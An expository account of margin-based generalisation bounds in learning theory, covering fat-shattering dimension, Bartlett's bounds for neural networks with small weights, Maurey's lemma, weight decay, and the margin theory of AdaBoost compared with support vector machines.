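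Kearns and Schapire proved that learning requires many examples when the fat-shattering dimension is large. If a set of functions shatters $m$ points with gap $\gamma$, any algorithm that reliably estimates the probabilities to within $\gamma$ needs at least about $0.18m$ examples. They left open whether a few examples are enough when the dimension is small.

Alon, Ben-David and colleagues proved in *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability* (first presented in 1993) that a set of functions with values between 0 and 1 has uniform convergence, for every distribution of the data, exactly when $\text{fat}(\gamma)$ is finite for every $\gamma > 0$.

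Alon and colleagues adapted the proof that Vapnik and Chervonenkis used for classifiers. Real-valued functions can take infinitely many values on a sample, so there is no finite number of labellings to count. They therefore rounded the outputs to a finite grid and counted how many functions differ from each other by at least two grid steps somewhere on the sample. If the fat-shattering dimension is finite, this number grows faster than a fixed power of the sample size $n$ but much more slowly than an exponential. The convergence bound multiplies it by a term that shrinks exponentially in $n$, so the bound still approaches zero as the sample grows.

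### A bound for the margin that the training set reveals

Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues (1996), in *A Framework for Structural Risk Minimisation*, and a longer paper that followed in 1998, used this result to close the gap in the theory of support vector machines. Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini restate their main theorem. Suppose a function $f$ from a fixed set classifies all $n$ training examples correctly, and its smallest raw margin on them turns out to be $\gamma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

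$$\text{error on new data} \le \frac{2}{n}\left(k\log_2\frac{8en}{k}\,\log_2(32n) + \log_2\frac{8n}{\delta}\right), \qquad k = \text{fat}(\gamma/8).$$

The number $k$ replaces the VC dimension, and Shawe-Taylor and colleagues called it the effective VC dimension. Nobody has to choose $\gamma$ in advance, because the proof divides the permitted probability of failure among the possible values of $k$, much as Sutherland's proof divides it among a series of caps on the norm. This weakens the bound only slightly, since the number of possible values appears only inside a logarithm.

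### Random signs and the Euclidean norm

To apply the theorem to a support vector machine, we need the fat-shattering dimension of linear functions $f(x) = w\cdot x$ with $\lVert w\rVert \le B$, on inputs of length at most $R$. It satisfies

$$\text{fat}(\gamma) \le \left(\frac{BR}{\gamma}\right)^2.$$

A short proof uses random signs. Suppose the functions shatter $m$ points with gap $\gamma$. For every choice of signs $b_1,\dots,b_m$ there is then a weight vector $w_b$, of length at most $B$, with $b_i(w_b\cdot x_i - r_i) \ge \gamma$ for each $i$. Adding up these $m$ inequalities gives

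$$w_b\cdot\sum_i b_i x_i - \sum_i b_i r_i \ge m\gamma.$$

Now choose the signs by flipping coins and take the average of both sides. Each $b_i r_i$ is as often positive as negative, so the thresholds disappear. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, which leaves

$$m\gamma \le B \times \text{average length of } \sum_i b_i x_i.$$

The sum on the right is a random walk whose $i$-th step is $x_i$, forwards or backwards. Its average squared length is

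$$\sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{i\ne j} (\text{average of } b_i b_j)\; x_i\cdot x_j = \sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^2 \le mR^2,$$

because two independent signs agree as often as they differ, so every cross term averages to zero. The average length is at most the square root of the average squared length, which is at most $R\sqrt m$. Therefore $m\gamma \le BR\sqrt m$, and dividing by $\gamma\sqrt m$ and squaring gives the result.

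Shattering $m$ points requires a total of $m\gamma$, but the random walk ends only about $\sqrt m$ steps from its starting point, so a short weight vector cannot reach that total once $m$ is large. The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates, so it also holds in the infinite-dimensional spaces that some kernels produce.

The bound cannot be improved if the space has enough dimensions. Suppose $m$ inputs of length $R$ are at right angles to each other, and let $w = (\gamma/R^2)\sum_i b_i x_i$. Then $w\cdot x_i = b_i\gamma$, as shattering requires, and $w$ has length $\gamma\sqrt m/R$, which is at most $B$ when $m \le (BR/\gamma)^2$.

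With $B = R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the fat-shattering dimension is at most 100, the same number as in Novikoff's theorem. But the error bound uses the dimension at scale $\gamma/8$, so $k$ can be as large as 6,400, and the bound also contains two logarithms. It falls below 100% only at about five million examples. A VC bound in a billion dimensions would need nearly three billion, so the new theorem was a great improvement in principle, but it was useless for estimating the error on the data sets of the time. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* later proved a bound of the same type with fewer logarithms and a constant of 9 or 18 instead of about 1,000.

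The bounds are loose partly because they allow for the worst possible set of points. *Data-dependent margin-based generalization bounds for classification* (Antos, Kégl and colleagues, 2002) proves that the fat-shattering dimension of the training inputs can replace the worst-case dimension. In a one-dimensional example with 1,000 evenly distributed inputs, this lowered the dimension by about 20% when the margin was small, and by more when the inputs were clustered.

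### Bartlett's theorem

The theorem of Shawe-Taylor and colleagues requires zero training error and depends on the smallest margin in the training set. Bartlett removed both restrictions in his 1996 paper. Take any set of real-valued functions, a margin $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a failure probability $\delta$ below one half. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function $f$ in the set satisfies

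$$\text{error on new data} < \left(\text{share of training examples with } y f(x) < \gamma\right) + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left(k\ln\frac{50en}{k}\,\log_2(1250n) + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)},$$

where $k = \text{fat}(\gamma/16)$. The first term counts examples that the function gets wrong and also those that it gets right by less than $\gamma$. Raising $\gamma$ increases this term and decreases the square root. The conference paper states the theorem for a $\gamma$ chosen in advance, which Bartlett called unnatural, and the full version makes it hold for all values at once.

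Bounds that allow errors shrink more slowly as the amount of data grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a hundred times as much data makes the bound of Shawe-Taylor and colleagues a hundred times smaller, but makes the square-root term in Bartlett's bound only ten times smaller.

The proof starts by clipping every output to the range from $-\gamma$ to $\gamma$, since anything beyond the margin makes no difference. It then compares the training sample with a second, imaginary sample, as Vapnik and Chervonenkis did. Bartlett replaced their list of possible labellings with a cover, a finite list of functions such that every function in the set is within $\gamma/2$ of one of them on all $2n$ points in the two samples. If a function classifies a point correctly by the full margin, its approximation in the cover also classifies that point correctly. The counting result of Alon and colleagues limits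 the size of the cover.

This does not contradict the older results that the VC bound is nearly the best possible, because those results concern algorithms and error estimates that use only the share of training examples a classifier gets wrong. Bartlett's bound also uses how far the outputs are from zero. It is also consistent with Baum and Haussler's converse, which shows that with too few examples per weight, any algorithm fails on some distributions. On such a distribution, a network with small weights will not get most training examples right by a wide margin, so Bartlett's bound is too large to guarantee a low error.

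Neural networks of the time were usually trained to minimise the squared difference between the output and a target of $+1$ or $-1$, not to maximise a margin. Bartlett observed that a small average squared error still ensures that most examples have a large margin. If the average is $s$, then at most a fraction $s/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the examples can have a margin below $\gamma$, because each of them adds at least $(1-\gamma)^2$ to the total squared error. With an average squared error of 0.04, at most 16% of the examples have a margin below 0.5.

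Under Bartlett's theorem, an example that narrowly misses the margin still counts as a complete error. For linear classifiers, Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini found a way to account for the size of the miss instead. They gave every possible input its own extra coordinate, which equals $\Delta$ for that input and zero for all others. If training example $i$ falls short of the margin by $s_i$, a weight of $y_i s_i/\Delta$ on its extra coordinate makes up the difference. The weight on a new input's extra coordinate is zero, so its prediction stays the same. The classifier now has the full margin on every training example, but the inputs and the weight vector have larger norms.

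Let $w$ have length 1 and let $D^2$ be the sum of the squared shortfalls. The product of the squared lengths is then $(R^2+\Delta^2)(1+D^2/\Delta^2)$, which has its minimum, $(R+D)^2$, at $\Delta^2 = RD$. Apart from constants, $(R+D)^2/\gamma^2$ therefore replaces $R^2/\gamma^2$ in the bound. With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and 100 examples that each fall short by 0.1, $D$ is 1 and the ratio rises from 100 to 400. This bound gave a proper justification for Cortes and Vapnik's soft margin with squared slacks.

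### Networks with any number of units

In the networks in Bartlett's paper, each sigmoid unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed, bounded function of limited slope, such as an S-shaped curve. The units form layers, ending in a single output unit. Bartlett limited the l1 norm of each unit's weights to $A$ but set no limit on the number of units. With $A = 10$, an output unit can have ten incoming weights of 1 or a million of 0.00001.

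With two layers, $d$ inputs and a limit on the output unit's weights only, he proved that, apart from logarithms and constants,

$$\text{fat}(\gamma) \lesssim \frac{A^2 d}{\gamma^2}.$$

The VC dimension of the same set of networks is infinite, because enough hidden units can fit any labelling. If the hidden units obey the same limit $A$ and each input lies between $-b$ and $b$, the bound becomes $b^2A^6\log d/\gamma^4$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The number of inputs has little effect, since raising it from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the bound.

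*Neural Network Learning* (Anthony and Bartlett, 2009), a textbook first published in 1999, gives an intuitive reason why small weights limit a network's capacity. If every unit simply outputs its weighted sum, the network computes a linear function of its inputs however many units and layers it has, so extra weights add nothing to its capacity. A sigmoid curve is nearly straight around zero, and units with small weights stay in that region, so the whole network is close to linear. Anthony and Bartlett also prove a capacity bound in terms of the number of weights $W$. At a fixed depth, the bound grows roughly as $W\log W$ and depends only logarithmically on the size of the weights. A network can thus have low capacity either because it has few weights or because its weights are small.

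### Maurey's lemma

Bartlett proved that the number of hidden units does not matter by showing that a small network can approximate a large one with small weights. He used a lemma that the statistician Andrew Barron attributed to Maurey.

Suppose the output is $f(x) = \sum_j w_j h_j(x)$, where the hidden units $h_j$ give values between $-1$ and 1 and the absolute weights add up to $A$. Dividing each absolute weight by $A$ gives numbers that add up to 1, which we can treat as probabilities. Draw a hidden unit at random with these probabilities and write down $A\,h_j(x)$, with a minus sign if $w_j$ is negative. On average, this gives exactly $f(x)$. Repeat the draw $k$ times, independently, and average the results. A single draw has a variance of at most $A^2$, so the average of $k$ draws has a variance of at most

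$$\frac{A^2}{k}.$$

Choosing $k$ units at random works like an opinion poll, whose accuracy depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country. At least one choice of $k$ units must have a mean squared error over the sample no larger than the average across random choices, so a good small network exists.

With $A = 5$, 400 draws are enough for a typical error of 0.25, whether the original network has a thousand hidden units or a billion. In general, a typical error of $\gamma$ requires about $(A/\gamma)^2$ units.

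Bartlett then counted the small networks. If a list of $N$ functions approximates every possible hidden unit well enough, there are at most $N^k$ ways to pick $k$ of them, so the logarithm of the number of networks is $k\log N$. A set that shatters $m$ points with a gap needs a cover whose size grows exponentially in $m$, so $m$ cannot be much larger than $k\log N$. Filling in $k = (A/\gamma)^2$ and limiting $\log N$ by the fat-shattering dimension of the hidden units gives, apart from logarithms and constants,

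$$\text{fat}_{\text{network}}(\gamma) \lesssim \left(\frac{A}{\gamma}\right)^2 \text{fat}_{\text{hidden}}\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{32A}\right).$$

The proof requires the l1 norm because it uses the absolute values of the weights as probabilities. It assumes very little about the hidden units, which can be any functions with bounded output and finite fat-shattering dimension.

### The price of depth

For deeper networks, Bartlett applied the same inequality once per layer. Errors in a hidden unit can grow by a factor of $A$ on their way through the next unit, so each layer has to be more accurate than the one above it by a factor of $cA$, where $c$ is a constant that the paper does not specify. The output layer contributes $(cA)^2/\gamma^2$, the layer below it $(cA)^4/\gamma^2$, the next one $(cA)^6/\gamma^2$, and so on. For $\ell$ layers the exponents add up to $2+4+\dots+2\ell = \ell(\ell+1)$,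 and the result is

$$\text{fat}(\gamma) \lesssim \frac{b^2\,(cA)^{\ell(\ell+1)}\log d}{\gamma^{2\ell}}.$$

The table shows how fast this grows for $cA = 2$ and a margin of 0.5.

| Layers | $(cA)^{\ell(\ell+1)}$ | $1/\gamma^{2\ell}$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 64 | 262,144 |
| 4 | about $10^6$ | 256 | about $2.7\times10^8$ |
| 5 | about $10^9$ | 1,024 | about $10^{12}$ |

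Ignoring logarithms, the number of training examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the fat-shattering dimension. Going from two layers to five therefore multiplies that number by about a billion in this case, or by about 17 million without the margin factor. This was less of a drawback in 1996 than it would be later, because networks then mostly had two or three layers. Bounds for deep networks from the 2010s grow less steeply with depth.

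The result is an upper bound, so deep networks with small weights may still generalise well, but this proof could not explain why.

### Weight decay before the theorem

People who trained neural networks had been keeping weights small for years. In *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (1991), Krogh and Hertz credit a 1987 paper by Geoffrey Hinton with showing that weight decay helps, and say that few people had noticed. They try to explain why it helps.

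Krogh and Hertz added $\tfrac12\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the training loss, which in gradient descent pulls each weight towards zero at a rate proportional to its size. For a linear network with fewer examples than weights, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. Given the single example $x = (1,1)$ with target 2, for instance, any weights that add up to 2 fit, including $(10,-8)$. Gradient descent without decay stays at $(10,-8)$ if it starts there, because the loss is already zero. A very small decay moves the weights along the line of perfect solutions to the shortest one, $(1,1)$. Krogh and Hertz argued that the shortest solution is the best choice on average, since the data contain no information about which perfect solution is correct.

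Decay also helps when the targets are noisy, because it stops the network from fitting some of the noise. The best $\lambda$ is the variance of the noise divided by the average squared weight of the function that produced the targets.

For nonlinear networks, they could show this only approximately and close to a solution, so they ran an experiment on NetTalk, a data set of English words and their pronunciations. They trained a network of about 8,400 weights on between 400 and 5,000 words. On 1,000 other words, weight decay clearly reduced the squared error. It also reduced the share of wrong phonemes, but by less.

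*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* gives another explanation, treating weight decay as data compression. Under a suitable code, the number of bits needed to write down the weights is proportional to the sum of their squares. In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) give the practical reason that large weights cause sharp transitions, so a small change in the input can change the output a lot.

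None of this guaranteed good generalisation for a network with more weights than examples. Krogh and Hertz themselves concluded, in line with Baum and Haussler, that nobody should expect it in that case. Bartlett's theorem shows that such a network can generalise well if its weights are small and its margins wide. He took his result to support both weight decay and early stopping, which ends training before the weights have grown large.

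Bartlett's theorem supports weight decay only loosely, because weight decay penalises the Euclidean norm and the theorem limits the l1 norm. In a unit with 10,000 incoming weights, the l1 norm can be a hundred times the Euclidean norm, and a hundredfold increase in $A$ multiplies the $A^6$ in the two-layer bound by $10^{12}$. Weight decay can therefore keep the Euclidean norm of a wide network small without making the bound small. Bartlett also offered the theorem only as a "plausible explanation" of why networks generalise. That explanation depends on whether trained networks have small weights, which the paper does not measure.

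### From linear classifiers to networks to votes

Bartlett traced the idea of using the size of the outputs to a 1982 book by Vapnik, which applied it to linear classifiers. The book's bounds concern the error on a particular test sample, and calculating them requires the classifier's outputs on both that sample and the training data. Shawe-Taylor and colleagues extended the idea to unseen data and then to general sets of functions, and Bartlett extended it to classifiers with training errors and to neural networks.

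Both conference papers date from 1996. The full version of Bartlett's, *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, came out in March 1998, the same year that Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and Lee published their margin theory of boosting. Bartlett's theorem about the size of the weights in neural networks therefore came before the corresponding theory for boosting and was one of its sources. A voting classifier has the same form as a two-layer network whose hidden units are the simple classifiers and whose output weights are the votes, and Bartlett had already limited the l1 norm of those weights. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2000) treated both networks and votes as combinations of simple classifiers when they improved the bounds for them.

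## 1995–1998: Boosting and the sum of the voting weights

### AdaBoost

A voting classifier has the same form as one of Bartlett's two-layer networks, but boosting builds it one simple classifier at a time. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, give the example of a gambler who wants a program to predict horse races. The gambler's expert friend can't write down a full theory of racing, but can suggest a rule of thumb for a particular set of races, such as betting on the horse with the best odds. Each rule is only a little better than guessing. A boosting algorithm chooses which races to show the expert next and sets the weight of each rule in the final prediction.

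Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked in 1988 whether one can always turn rules that are slightly better than chance into an accurate classifier. Schapire found a way in 1989 and Freund found a faster one a year later, but users of these early algorithms had to know in advance how much better than chance the rules would be. AdaBoost, short for "adaptive boosting", removed this requirement. Freund and Schapire (1995) introduced it in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*.

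AdaBoost gives each of the $n$ training examples an importance, which starts at $1/n$. In round $t$, a base learning algorithm looks for a simple classifier $h_t$, with outputs $+1$ and $-1$, that does well on the important examples. Its error $\varepsilon_t$ is the total importance of the examples it gets wrong. AdaBoost then gives it the voting weight

$$\alpha_t = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon_t}{\varepsilon_t},$$

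which is zero for a classifier no better than a coin flip and grows as the error shrinks. Next, AdaBoost multiplies the importance of each misclassified example by $e^{\alpha_t}$ and that of every other example by $e^{-\alpha_t}$, and rescales them all to add up to 1. After $T$ rounds, the prediction is the sign of $F(x) = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t(x)$.

In his lecture slides *Boosting*, Schapire works through three rounds of boosting on ten points in the plane, using base classifiers that split the plane along a vertical or horizontal line.

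| Round | Error | Voting weight | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 46% |

Each classifier gets three of the ten points wrong. After round 1, the three misclassified points have an importance of 1/6 each and the other seven have 1/14 each, so the misclassified points have half of the total. The same happens after every round, so the latest classifier would do no better than chance on the new importances, and the base learner has to find a different one. The three classifiers here make their mistakes on different points, so the vote gets all ten right.

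### Two million nodes and no overfitting

AdaBoost's results on real data were hard to reconcile with the theory of the time. Schapire and colleagues trained it on 16,000 images from the "letter" data set and tested it on another 4,000. The images show distorted capital letters in 20 fonts, and each is summarised by 16 numbers. The base learner was C4.5, Ross Quinlan's program for building decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple tests.

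A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. Leo Breiman's bagging method trains each tree on a random resample of the data and gives all trees an equal vote. With 1,000 trees, bagging lowered the error to 6.6% and AdaBoost lowered it to 3.1%.

After only five trees, AdaBoost classified every training example correctly and had a test error of 8.4%. Surprisingly, the test error kept falling as AdaBoost added more trees. By round 1,000, the vote contained more than two million tree nodes, over a hundred for every training example.

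Freund and Schapire had earlier analysed AdaBoost with Baum and Haussler's method of counting parameters. Leaving out logarithms and constants, their bound is

$$\text{error on new data} \lesssim \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{Td}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the base classifiers. Between rounds 5 and 1,000 the training error stays at zero and the square root becomes 14 times larger, so the bound gets much worse while the classifier gets much better. Harris Drucker and Corinna Cortes were the first to notice this pattern, and Quinlan and Breiman found it too.

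The older analysis is sometimes right that test error rises with more rounds. Schapire shows this happening on a small heart-disease data set, with decision stumps (trees with a single test) as the base classifiers. But a theory that predicts overfitting every time can't explain why boosting so often doesn't overfit.

### What changes after the training error reaches zero

Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and Lee presented their answer at a conference in 1997 and published it in full in October 1998. The training error records only whether each prediction is right, and they looked at how decisive the vote was as well. They divided the voting weights by their sum, which gives

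$$f(x) = \frac{\sum_t \alpha_t h_t(x)}{\sum_t \alpha_t}.$$

The margin $y f(x)$ now lies between $-1$ and $1$. In the ten-point example, the points that the third classifier gets wrong have a margin of only 0.08, because that classifier has 46% of the vote and the other two have 54%. The one point that all three get right has a margin of 1. With 26 letters, the margin is the correct letter's share of the vote minus the share of the most popular wrong letter.

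Schapire's slides give the figures for the letter data.

| | 5 trees | 100 trees | 1,000 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Test error | 8.4% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Training examples with margin below 0.5 | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Smallest margin | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Most of the drop in test error and most of the change in the margins come between rounds 5 and 100. AdaBoost achieves this partly by lowering the margins of the easy examples to well below 1. Bagging gives as many as half of the examples a unanimous vote, but it leaves many more examples than AdaBoost does with a margin near zero.

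Schapire and colleagues found the same contrast on satellite images and vehicle silhouettes. When combining C4.5 trees, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly, but boosting had fewer small margins and a lower test error on all three data sets. These were single runs, and the two methods can produce trees of different sizes, which somewhat confounds the comparison. Boosted stumps also had small margins. Schapire and colleagues presumed that this did little harm because stumps are so simple, which means that margins alone are not enough to rank two classifiers.

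### The margin theorem

The theorem combines the margins with the complexity of the base classifiers. Suppose the base classifiers come from a finite set $H$ with $|H|$ members, such as all trees of a certain size over yes-or-no features. Write $\theta$ for a margin threshold, to keep it apart from the Euclidean margin $\gamma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every weighted vote $f$ over $H$ satisfies, for every $\theta > 0$ at once,

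$$\text{error on new data} \le \left(\text{share of training examples with } y f(x) \le \theta\right) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac1n\left(\frac{\ln n\,\ln|H|}{\theta^2} + \ln\frac1\delta\right)}\right),$$

where $O$ hides a constant factor. The number of rounds $T$ does not appear. A vote of a thousand trees has the same bound as a vote of five if their margins are the same, and a better one if its margins are larger. The theorem covers any method of choosing the votes, including bagging. For an infinite set of base classifiers with VC dimension $d$, the product $\ln n\,\ln|H|$ becomes $d\ln^2(n/d)$.

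A slightly weaker version follows from Bartlett's theorem on networks, but Schapire and colleagues found a shorter proof. Their proof replaces the large vote with a small committee of $N$ base classifiers, drawn at random with the scaled voting weights as probabilities, as in Maurey's lemma.

For any one example $x$, the unweighted average $g(x)$ of the committee's outputs has expected value $f(x)$. The Chernoff bound limits the probability that an average of independent draws is far from its expected value. Here, it shows that $g(x)$ exceeds $f(x)$ by more than $\theta/2$ with probability at most $e^{-N\theta^2/8}$, and the same bound holds for $g(x)$ falling below $f(x)$ by more than $\theta/2$.

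If $f$ gets a new example wrong, then $y f(x) \le 0$, and the committee's margin on it is almost certainly at most $\theta/2$. So, averaging over the random draws of the committee,

$$\text{error of } f \text{ on new data} \le P_{\text{new}}\!\left(y g(x) \le \tfrac{\theta}{2}\right) + e^{-N\theta^2/8}.$$

The small committee lets us relate margins on new data to margins on training data. There are at most $|H|^N$ possible committees, and the margin of each can take only $N+1$ values, so only $N+1$ thresholds matter. For a fixed committee and threshold, the chance that the share of training examples with margins below the threshold understates the true share by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Adding these chances over all committees and thresholds shows that, with high probability, no training share is far below the true share.

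Finally, we get back from the committee to the original vote. A training example with $y f(x) > \theta$ almost certainly has $y g(x) > \theta/2$, with the same small chance of an exception as before. Putting the pieces together gives

$$\text{error on new data} \le \left(\text{share with } y f(x) \le \theta\right) + 2e^{-N\theta^2/8} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{N(N+1)^2|H|^N}{\delta}}.$$

A larger committee approximates the full vote more closely, which shrinks the exponential term, but there are more possible committees of that size, so the square-root term grows. Schapire and colleagues obtain the theorem by setting the committee size $N$ to $(4/\theta^2)\ln(n/\ln|H|)$, rounded up. With a margin of 0.5, a million base classifiers to choose from and 10,000 examples, the committee has 106 members, regardless of how many classifiers are in the full vote.

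The argument is an indirect version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Even an enormous vote makes nearly the same predictions as some simple rule if its margins are wide.

### How loose the bound is

For large $n$, the part of the bound that comes on top of the margin count is close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n\,\ln|H|}{n\,\theta^2}}.$$

With $|H| = 10^6$ and $\theta = 0.5$, this is about 0.32 for 10,000 examples and 0.11 for 100,000. At 99% confidence, the full formula gives 0.35 and 0.12. A data set of 100,000 examples was large for the time, and an 11% guarantee is still weak for a method that often does much better.

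A million base classifiers is also a small set, since twenty yes-or-no choices are enough to specify one of them. The trees in the letter experiment had more than 2,000 nodes each. If about half of them test one of the 16 features, there are at least $16^{1000}$ ways to choose the features alone, which makes $\ln|H|$ about 2,770. With 16,000 examples and a margin of 0.5, the formula then gives roughly 3.7, or 370%. The bound is therefore vacuous on the data that motivated it, where the actual test error was 3.1%.

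Schapire and colleagues called their bounds "very loose" and claimed only that the bounds explain the shape of the learning curves qualitatively. They mentioned experiments by Breiman and others in which raising the smallest margin often increased the test error, and took these as a sign that the theory was incomplete. They left tighter bounds as an open problem. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) proved one that is asymptotically tight for finite $H$, and *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (2026) proved a bound that matches the known lower bound for AdaBoost itself up to a constant factor.

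### Why AdaBoost raises the margins

The margin theorem applies to any vote, so it doesn't explain why AdaBoost in particular ends up with wide margins. The update rule partly explains this. After several rounds, an example's importance is proportional to $e^{-yF(x)}$, so the examples with the smallest margins matter most. One with $yF(x) = 1$ has about seven times the importance of one with $yF(x) = 3$, although the vote classifies both correctly. AdaBoost therefore continues to emphasise examples with small margins when the training error is zero.

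Schapire and colleagues turned this into a theorem about the training set:

$$\text{share of training examples with } y f(x) \le \theta \;\le\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_t^{\,1-\theta}(1-\varepsilon_t)^{1+\theta}}.$$

To prove this, let $Z_t$ be the number by which AdaBoost divides the importances in round $t$ to make them add up to 1. The misclassified examples contribute $\varepsilon_t e^{\alpha_t}$ to $Z_t$ and the others contribute $(1-\varepsilon_t)e^{-\alpha_t}$. With AdaBoost's choice of $\alpha_t$, both contributions equal $\sqrt{\varepsilon_t(1-\varepsilon_t)}$, so $Z_t = 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_t(1-\varepsilon_t)}$. After $T$ rounds, example $i$ has importance $e^{-y_iF(x_i)}/(n\prod_t Z_t)$. Since the importances add up to 1, the average of $e^{-yF(x)}$ over the training set equals $\prod_t Z_t$.

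Let $A = \sum_t\alpha_t$. If an example has $y f(x) \le \theta$, then $yF(x) \le \theta A$, so $e^{\theta A - yF(x)}$ is at least 1. The share of such examples is therefore at most the average of $e^{\theta A - yF(x)}$, which equals $e^{\theta A}\prod_t Z_t$. Substituting the values of $\alpha_t$ and $Z_t$ gives the theorem.

Suppose every base classifier has an error of 30%. The theorem then gives these limits:

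| Margin $\theta$ | Factor per round | Share at or below $\theta$ after 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.917 | at most 0.02% | practically 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.956 | at most 1.1% | practically 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.998 | at most 78% | at most 8.7% |
| 0.3 | 1.041 | no limit | no limit |

In general, if each base classifier beats chance by at least $g$ (0.2 here), the share of examples below any margin up to $g$ shrinks exponentially. Better base classifiers therefore lead to wider margins, which is consistent with the small margins of the stumps. If $g$ is known in advance, a slightly different algorithm can reach margins up to nearly $2g$.

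In practice, the errors rise towards 50% as AdaBoost concentrates on harder examples. The theorem remains useful only if they rise slowly, and Schapire and colleagues could not tell in general when they would.

Together, the two theorems suggest that boosting should do badly only if the base classifiers are too complex for the amount of data, or if their errors rise too much too quickly. This account of failure is testable but incomplete, because boosting often works where neither theorem guarantees anything.

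### Averaging is not always smoothing

Breiman and others argued instead that voting works by reducing variance, the part of the error that comes from chance features of the particular training set, much as averaging several measurements cancels out some of the noise. Schapire and colleagues thought this explanation was helpful for bagging but insufficient for boosting. On an artificial data set called "ringnorm", boosting stumps cut the error from 40.6% to 12.2%, but the variance, by Breiman's definition, rose from 6.7% to 8.0%. They did not check whether the rise was statistically significant, but the error clearly did not fall because of a large drop in variance.

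Schapire and colleagues showed by example that a vote can be much more complex than its members, contrary to the related intuition that voting only smooths their predictions. Their example uses the classifiers that predict $+1$ at a single point and $-1$ everywhere else, or the reverse, together with the two that predict the same label everywhere. This set is very simple, since it can label three points in every way but can never split four points two against two.

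A vote over this set can nevertheless fit any training set. For $n$ training examples, it needs $2n$ classifiers, two per example. The first gives the right label at that example and the opposite label everywhere else. The second gives the example's label everywhere. On a training example, the correct label wins by two votes because the rest cancel. On any other input, all the votes cancel and the result is a tie, so the vote has only memorised the training labels.

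AdaBoost would slowly find a vote of this kind, with zero training error and very high error on new data. The problem shows up in the margins but not in the training error. Winning by two votes out of $2n$ gives a margin of $1/n$, or 0.001 with 1,000 examples. To keep the margin count at zero, $\theta$ has to be below $1/n$, which makes the other term of the bound far greater than 1.

### Boosting and support vector machines

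Like a support vector machine, a weighted vote is a linear classifier in a huge space. For the vote, this space has one coordinate for each possible base classifier. If $h(x)$ is the vector of all the base classifiers' predictions on $x$ and $\alpha$ is the vector of voting weights, then $F(x) = \alpha\cdot h(x)$.

Freund and Schapire put the two margins into one formula:

$$\frac{y\,\alpha\cdot h(x)}{\lVert\alpha\rVert\,\lVert h(x)\rVert}.$$

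For support vector machines, the norms of the weights and the features are both Euclidean. For boosting, the weights have the l1 norm, and the norm of the features is the largest absolute value of any coordinate, which is always 1 if the base classifiers output only plus and minus one.

The choice of norm matters most when few coordinates are relevant. Suppose there are 10,000 base classifiers, the correct label is always the majority vote of three of them, and those three have weight 1 while the rest have weight 0. In the closest votes, two are right and one is wrong, so $y\,\alpha\cdot h(x) = 1$. The l1 norm of the weights is 3, so the boosting margin is 1/3. The Euclidean norms are $\sqrt3$ for the weights and 100 for the features, so the Euclidean margin is about 0.006. Most of the length of the feature vector comes from the 9,997 irrelevant coordinates, which don't affect the boosting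 margin.

The comparison can also favour the Euclidean margin. Suppose that each input has exactly one of 100 features on, with value 1, and that the label depends only on which feature is on. Weights of plus or minus one on all 100 features then give a Euclidean margin of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$ but a boosting margin of only $1/100$.

The two methods also search the space differently. A support vector machine handles all coordinates at once through a kernel and solves a quadratic programming problem. Boosting uses the base learner to find one useful coordinate at a time, and Schapire and colleagues describe it as an approximate method for linear programming. Much of the practical work therefore goes into choosing the kernel for a support vector machine and the base learner for boosting. The original support vector machine maximises the smallest margin, whereas AdaBoost minimises a sum over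 all examples in which small margins count exponentially more.

### A norm without a penalty

*Boosting Algorithms as Gradient Descent*, by Mason, Bartlett and colleagues, describes AdaBoost as gradient descent on the average of $e^{-yF(x)}$. In each round, AdaBoost picks the base classifier that lowers this loss fastest, then the voting weight that lowers it most. The loss contains no norm of the voting weights, whereas a support vector machine includes $\lVert w\rVert^2$ in the quantity it minimises. Nothing in AdaBoost's procedure keeps the voting weights small, and their sum grows with every round.

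The l1 norm enters the theory of boosting only when $F$ is divided by the sum of the voting weights to compute the margins. The margin theorem concerns this scaled vote, $f$, while the exponential loss depends on the unscaled $F$. Once every training example is classified correctly, doubling all the voting weights lowers the loss without changing any prediction or normalised margin. A low loss therefore does not prove that the margins are wide, although later work showed that boosting with small steps approaches the largest possible l1 margin.

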